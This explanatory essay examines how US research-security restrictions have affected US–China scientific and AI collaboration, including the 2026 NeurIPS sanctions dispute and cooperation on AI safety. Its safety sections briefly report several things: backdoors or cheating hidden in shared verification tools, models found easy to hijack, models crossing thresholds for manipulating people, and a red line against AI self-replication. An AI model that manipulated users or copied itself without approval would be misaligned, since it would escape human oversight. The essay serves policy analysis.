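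The estimate depends on people who posted CVs on a research website, and on software that guesses ethnicity from names. The decline began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, which makes it hard to attribute the decline to that program. Flynn and colleagues blame a hostile climate more than any particular rule. The effects extended to Chinese Americans and people with no professional ties to China, and applications fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. Earlier research found no rise in student visa refusals that would explain the fall.

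Studies of the effect on Chinese science conflict. Aghion and colleagues found that researchers in China replaced their lost American co-authors, but with people who had weaker publication records, and that the most productive researchers lost the most. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among researchers in China. Aghion's team defined exposure as working with Americans and used data up to 2021, while Flynn's defined it as citing American papers and used data up to 2019. Losing a co-author may matter more than losing touch with American research, because anyone can still read the papers.

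Aghion and colleagues also extrapolate from their result to estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, rather than 60,000, if the collaborations had not been lost. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that other scientists were affected as much as those who depended heavily on Americans. They put the loss in total publications at only 4 per cent.

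### Joint papers in AI

None of these studies isolates AI, but there are several counts of joint AI papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that the research network had been splitting since 2022. Marina Zhang, the lead author, told The Wire China that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found the same peak across a wider set of technologies and said in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that research-security policies had had an effect.

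The exact year of the peak is less certain than this agreement suggests. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, once reported a slight fall in joint US–China AI papers from a 2019 peak. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford's 2023 AI Index as showing growth of 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the smallest rise since 2010. If so, the number can't have peaked in 2019. The same work describes a "significant contraction" in cooperation, although the figure it cites shows slower growth, not a fall. An earlier dataset from ETO, a project that tracks emerging technology, also showed no decline in joint AI papers at a time when US–China papers in all subjects were falling. Databases differ in what they count as AI and in how quickly they add recent papers.

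Research collaboration with China remains large despite any decline. In 2025 China was still the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

Joint AI papers also seem to be better than average, or at least more widely read. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) compared joint papers with others from the same year that had equally large teams and a senior author at the same institution. Chinese papers with American co-authors were cited more throughout 2005–2018. American papers with Chinese co-authors were cited more only from about 2015, but by then the gain was similar for both countries.

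The gain may arise because only promising projects survive a 12-hour time difference. To test this, AlShebli and colleagues looked at papers co-written by South Koreans and Canadians, who face a similar difference, and found no such gain. Part of the gain could still be publicity, which the test doesn't rule out. China and the United States have the two largest AI research communities, and colleagues in both are likely to notice and cite a paper with authors in both. It would still be a loss to science if good papers found fewer readers.

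Scientists' moves between countries also lead to later partnerships. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China were nearly 20 times as likely to work with Americans as similar scientists who had not. If fewer Chinese students train in America, joint papers will probably keep falling for years, whatever happens to the rules.

### Policy, pandemic or China's growth?

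COVID-19 closed borders and laboratories just as the new policies took effect. Scientific American reports that Zhang thinks the pandemic made an existing decline worse. Stanford's researchers saw small falls in AI collaboration between most other countries too, which points to a common cause. But the pandemic can't explain all of the damage, because Jia and colleagues found that citations began to drop in 2019, and the student data end before the first lockdown.

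China's growth is harder to separate from policy, because it lowers the share of joint papers even if nobody stops collaborating. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that China's output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while papers written only within China rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Subtracting gives the number with a foreign co-author:

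604,000 − 464,000 = 140,000 in 2018

1,310,000 − 1,080,000 = 230,000 in 2025

International papers therefore rose by nearly two-thirds while their share fell from 23 to 18 per cent. (Wagner's conference draft gives total growth as 54 per cent, but its own figures more than double.)

These totals cover every foreign partner, so they could hide a fall in work with Americans. Aghion and colleagues found that the European share of co-authors on Chinese papers rose steadily, while the American share rose until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The pandemic and China's growth should have affected both shares, so the contrast is the best evidence that something specific to the United States mattered.

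Wagner doubts that policy drove the pattern, because the share of international papers fell least in computer science, engineering and other dual-use fields and most in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Rules meant to protect sensitive technology should have had the opposite effect. But the NIH, which funds medical research, pursued more scientists than any other agency, so policy could partly explain the steep falls in health fields. Wagner's own explanation is that medical research within China was growing fast.

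Wagner also found that computer scientists in China had begun to use fewer security-related words in their titles and abstracts, while such words became more common worldwide. The sample is small and the result preliminary. If these scientists are describing the same work in blander words, the restrictions have made sensitive research harder to spot.

American rules probably explain only part of the fall in scientific collaboration between the United States and China. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that the two countries' tendency to work together began to fall in 2015, and student numbers began to fall in 2016. Prosecutions and disclosure rules came later and probably reinforced a change that politics had begun. Repealing a particular rule might therefore bring back fewer collaborators than its critics hope.

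### The NeurIPS dispute

In 2026 a web link caused a boycott of NeurIPS, one of AI's main conferences. The year before, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China.

On 23 March the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for authors. Its rules barred the foundation from providing "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a search tool from the Treasury's sanctions office for the names of these organisations. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS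 has to follow.

The difference matters because the Treasury keeps several lists. The main one bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and companies on it. Another only bars them from investing in certain Chinese companies, including Huawei and SenseTime. The tool searches both lists but not the Commerce Department's Entity List. So the handbook would apparently have excluded a Huawei engineer's paper on language models but not a Harbin Institute of Technology paper on drone swarms.

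The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by urging Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The next day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). CAST then stopped paying for members to attend and said it would no longer count papers accepted by NeurIPS as research results in its funding programmes, The Standard reported. Some researchers outside China protested too, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers.

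NeurIPS reversed the policy on 27 March, four days after publishing it. The organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and linked to the narrower list instead. They still have to comply with that list, which by Tang's count includes about 873 Chinese entities, so some Chinese organisations presumably remain excluded. NeurIPS said its corrected policy matched that of other international conferences.

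CAST kept its penalty after the apology, though reports differ on how severe it is. The Wire China wrote that CAST would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses scientists, while The Standard added that it would still recognise their academic impact if Chinese academic societies evaluated them. Either way, young researchers have a reason to submit elsewhere. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit, for fear that a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

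The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. NeurIPS's website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), still lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group on the organising committee, so the boycott is not complete. The site doesn't give accepted papers by country. If a count shows a sharp fall in papers from China since 2025, that would suggest the boycott held, but it would not show whether the missing researchers had stopped working with foreigners or had only published elsewhere.

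No official had ordered the original policy. The organisers excluded too many people because they misjudged what the law required. Chinese institutions then punished their own researchers for taking part. The Treasury had settled a similar question in 2004, when it withdrew a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

### How much loss is acceptable?

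Supporters of the restrictions can accept these estimates and still think the policy is right. CSIS notes that cutting China's access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider harm, though it wants policymakers to know what that harm is. Governments often give up trade and convenience for security, and there is no reason to exempt science.

Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on what it prevents. A restriction pays for itself if

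p × D > C

where C is the value of the research lost, D is the damage if the PLA gains a particular capability, and p is how far the restriction lowers the chance of that happening. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a rule costs $100 million a year in lost research and the United States would have to spend $5 billion to counter a new Chinese sonar. The rule is worth having if it cuts the chance of that sonar by more than 2 percentage points a year.

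A rule that kept a specialist from teaching a weapons laboratory to make a new explosive might well meet that low threshold. A rule that prevents a joint paper on a public machine learning method probably would not, because the PLA can read the paper anyway and p is close to zero. Nobody outside government can supply the real numbers, and officials have not published theirs.

Some supporters care less about the absolute cost than about which country loses more. By that test the restrictions look better. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss per affected researcher was about the same in both countries, and that in 2018 some 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, compared with 99,000 in the United States working with Chinese colleagues. But the test counts a setback to a cancer laboratory in Shanghai as a gain for the United States, which makes little sense for medical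 research. It also leaves out the students who stayed away. Most would have joined the American workforce, so the United States lost them while China lost little. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a paper for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) argues that a more closed system would need large new investment to replace this labour and finds little sign of it.

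Philip Altbach of Boston College, who studies universities, gave Times Higher Education his own advice after the Pentagon ordered its audits: keep the research ties with China, but verify them. Verification also costs money, and it would not have caught every hidden post. But much of the measured damage fell on people who had nothing to verify. If a Chinese American engineer with no partners in China leaves for Canada, or a student from Beijing chooses Toronto because the United States seems hostile, the restrictions have prevented no transfer to the PLA, so even a small loss to science is too much.

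## What have the restrictions cost cooperation on AI safety?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. The field is so small that a collapse in joint safety work would barely change the counts of papers and students that economists use to measure the wider loss from the restrictions.

Cooperation takes several forms. Governments test models together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Scientists try to agree on danger thresholds, often called red lines, that no AI system should cross. They also write papers together and hold private dialogues that usually end in a public statement.

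Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, where countries pursue a common goal independently, from collaboration, where they work on it together. The ministers from 27 countries and the European Union who signed a safety statement in Seoul in 2024 were coordinating, while the institutes that tested o1 were collaborating. Research-security rules barely affect the signing of a statement, which requires no exchange of code, data or equipment, but they can much more easily restrict joint testing, which requires all three.

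### Why rivals cooperate

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety while preparing for nuclear war with each other. In the early 1960s the Americans shared with the Soviets basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Safer Soviet weapons benefited the Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped them agree on how to verify limits on testing.

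Bucknall and colleagues think similar reasons apply to AI. A dangerous system built in one country could cause damage in another, and neither government can manage that risk alone. Rivals might also want to avoid frightening each other by accident. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Scientists also have more ordinary reasons to work together, such as wanting a partner who is good at the subject. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that place since. But Americans wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. The complete data also end in 2022, before many of the current restrictions.

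### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a research institute that the city and national governments helped set up in 2018. It develops large models and holds an annual conference that attracts the heads of Chinese AI companies. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

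A year later, on 25 March 2025, the US Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced 80 additions, 12 of them for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese customers with close ties to the "military-industrial complex". It does not name the academy. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports the review committee's finding that the academy and a Beijing company had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The finding covers both together, so it is unclear whether officials think the academy itself designed chips.

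The government did not publish its evidence. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved in activities against American interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials could therefore list the academy without showing that the PLA had used any of its models.

The academy denied the charge, saying it was shocked and that the decision had no factual basis. It described itself as a private non-profit body and said its research is public. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* reports the academy's claim that it has released around 200 models, which have been downloaded nearly 600 million times. In the state-run China Daily, the academy also cited its part in international safety dialogues (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

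Neither side's argument is very strong. The academy is hard to describe as private when state bodies helped to found it, but state support is not evidence of weapons work. Militaries can use published models, as PLA researchers did when they adapted Meta's Llama. However, if the PLA gets the academy's models by downloading them, the listing does not prevent that.

As with the listed universities, American safety researchers can still publish with the academy's scientists, but they need a licence to send them a server or unreleased test software. The restrictions also cover some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including most advanced AI chips. Under its risk review, the Pentagon cannot fund any project involving the academy, even one about preventing accidents.

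The Wire China expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. That was reasonable, but nobody appears to have counted the academy's foreign safety projects before and after March 2025. Some contact did continue, as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, spoke at the academy's conference that June. But the listing doesn't restrict talks, so we can learn little from his about joint experiments.

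### Which safety topics can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues set out four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps you. It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They considered how far each danger applies to four kinds of work.

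| Kind of work | Example | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's chips and security | Agree beforehand exactly what they may measure |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standard to suit its own companies | Write down only what everyone already knows |
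| Infrastructure | A computing cluster that several countries share | A partner uses it to build something harmful | Share testing software instead of computers |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | Partners learn how to get more out of a model | Test less sensitive things, such as biased answers |

They judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than the other two, but rule out none of the four. Their judgements come from reasoning about each kind of work, not from cases in which cooperation went wrong, and they did not try to weigh the benefits. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have an interest in such cooperation being possible, but the arguments are specific enough to check.

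Take verification. Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI diffusion rule. An inspector could work out the most that a data centre can have done from

operations ≤ number of chips × speed of each chip × time

A centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, just under the threshold. The inspector needs to know what chips the centre has and how long they ran, but doesn't need to see the model, its code or its training data. Nobody could use this arithmetic, or a better way of counting chips, to build a more capable AI.

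Inspections are difficult in practice because a visitor who counts chips may also notice how the guards work and which equipment is vulnerable. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, addressed a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. A rival that helped design an electronic counter might build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Some designs would also require detailed knowledge of the chips, which export controls already cover. Still, scientists could do a lot of the research without revealing anything sensitive.

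Tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks are much riskier to share. The tester has to find the most the model can do, because a model that fails a clumsy test may still be dangerous when a skilled person uses it. The techniques that get the best performance out of a model also make it more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Anyone who wants to build a hacking system can also use a good test to measure their progress. If the test uses realistic targets, the partner may learn about weaknesses in real systems, and testing an unreleased model together gives the partner access to it.

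The risk of cooperating on a test depends on its subject. Chinese and American researchers could study how often models give biased answers, or how to tell when a model has seen the test questions during training, with little risk. The label "evaluations" is therefore too broad to base a rule on, and a reviewer would have to read the proposal.

Some safety methods are useful to armies for the more basic reason that they make models work better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, makes models safer and also much more helpful. A general might refuse to use a chatbot that ignores instructions and invents facts. A method that fixed both faults would be good for hospitals, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to military use. Armies could read about such a method in a paper, though, whoever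 wrote it.

### Cooperation as a way in

Critics of cooperation can make a good case even if Chinese safety researchers sincerely want to prevent disasters, because those researchers may still have to share what they learn with an institute that answers to the state. Safety work also gives people a respectable reason to ask how a rival's best models behave and where they fail. If the American finding about the Beijing academy is right, the dialogues put an institute that builds models for the military in regular contact with some of the West's leading researchers.

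The critics have some historical support. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint ventures between American and Chinese firms significantly boosted China's technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head later founded a leading Chinese AI company. But the same laboratory produced residual networks in 2015, a way of training much deeper neural networks that developers everywhere now use. Americans benefited from that at least as much as anyone. Neither example is about safety, and people get far less access from a dialogue lasting a few days than from working in a laboratory for years.

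Safety talks also give each government a chance to learn about the other's AI work. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see a similar chance to learn about the United States. This motive has nothing to do with safety, but it is probably one reason both governments keep attending, and it also gives them a reason to send people who won't say much.

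### What scientists still do together

Meetings continued after the listing. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore, and the next month they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The organisers included scientists from MIT, Berkeley and Tsinghua University. The document divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. It also identifies work that competitors could share because it gives nobody much of an advantage, just as rival aircraft makers exchange safety information. This is close to the argument of Bucknall and colleagues, a much smaller group.

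The Singapore Consensus lists topics worth studying but commits nobody to study them, or to do so with foreigners. It is good evidence that Chinese and American scientists can still meet and agree, but it doesn't show how many then start a project together.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants, including Geoffrey Hinton, called on governments to agree on red lines and ways to verify them. A Chinese institute other than the Beijing academy hosted the meeting, but earlier meetings had moved between Britain, China and Italy, so this does not show that the academy lost its place.

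Chinese institutes also publish safety research that foreigners can read. That July Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. (The laboratory is separate from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which Strategy Risks examined for its ties to surveillance.) The framework sets red lines for unacceptable danger and yellow lines as early warnings. The laboratory then tested recent models against them and reported that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

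Thresholds like these allow coordination without a contract or a licence, because an American company can compare its own limits with the laboratory's. But the company can't tell from the report alone whether the laboratory tested the models well, and checking would mean sharing test questions, which may be sensitive.

Openly released models make some cooperation unnecessary. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, downloaded and ran DeepSeek's models without the company's help, and reported that they were much easier to hijack than American ones. It could not have done this with a model that a Chinese company kept private, and Chinese testers cannot do it with the leading American models.

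### The official talks of 2026

Official contact on AI has grown as the research restrictions have tightened. The two governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the two governments held it that September as part of their trade negotiations.

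At those September talks the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that they kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving out the biggest grievance probably made agreement easier. On 25 and 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

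The two governments' announcements differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject "super intelligence". China's State Council said "in November 2026" and called it AI, according to the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More seriously, the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It is therefore unclear whether a stolen model, a hospital shut down by a hacking program or a drone that fired without orders would qualify.

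By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place. Scientists could help work out the channel's details at little risk. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident among promising subjects for cooperation, along with rules on which incidents are serious enough to report and whom to tell.

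Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major" operations. The narrower version would exclude most uses of AI in war, such as picking out a tank in a video. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions keeping AI under human control but not military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

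The American rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on its military use. He seems to be right so far, because Chinese officials did not cancel the meeting or reject the dialogue over the new rule. The restrictions have therefore not visibly closed the official channel between the two governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

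Some American officials want to keep the talks modest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If that view prevails, the talks may never produce any agreement that would need verifying.

### Which losses are documented?

The documented losses are mostly legal ones. The Beijing academy can't freely receive American equipment or unreleased software, and the Pentagon can't pay for work with the academy. Nobody has shown that a particular safety project ended as a result.

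The dispute over NeurIPS comes closest to a measured loss. Many safety researchers present their work there, and the China Association for Science and Technology gave Chinese scientists a reason to stay away in 2026. Some of those who stayed away probably work on safety, but nobody has counted them. American rules were not the only cause of absences, because China's own policies also played a part. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

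The larger losses are feared but not confirmed. A Chinese American scientist who has stopped applying for federal grants may also have stopped answering emails from Beijing about red lines for AI. A young researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory may have decided that an American co-author is more trouble than the paper is worth. Surveys and interviews in other fields make both plausible, but neither decision would leave a record.

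Researchers could look for an effect by extending Bucknall and colleagues' count of joint safety papers past 2022. If US-Chinese papers fell after 2023 while US-British papers did not, that would suggest the restrictions or the politics around them had done some damage to cooperation. The numbers would be small, and the count would leave out the dialogues, which often produce statements instead of papers. There are probably too few joint papers on verification alone to show an effect, although lost cooperation would be hardest to justify on that subject.

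American funding rules make no exception for AI safety research. Because Shanghai Jiao Tong University is on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon would need a waiver to fund joint work by a computer scientist there and one at MIT on a better way to count a data centre's chips.
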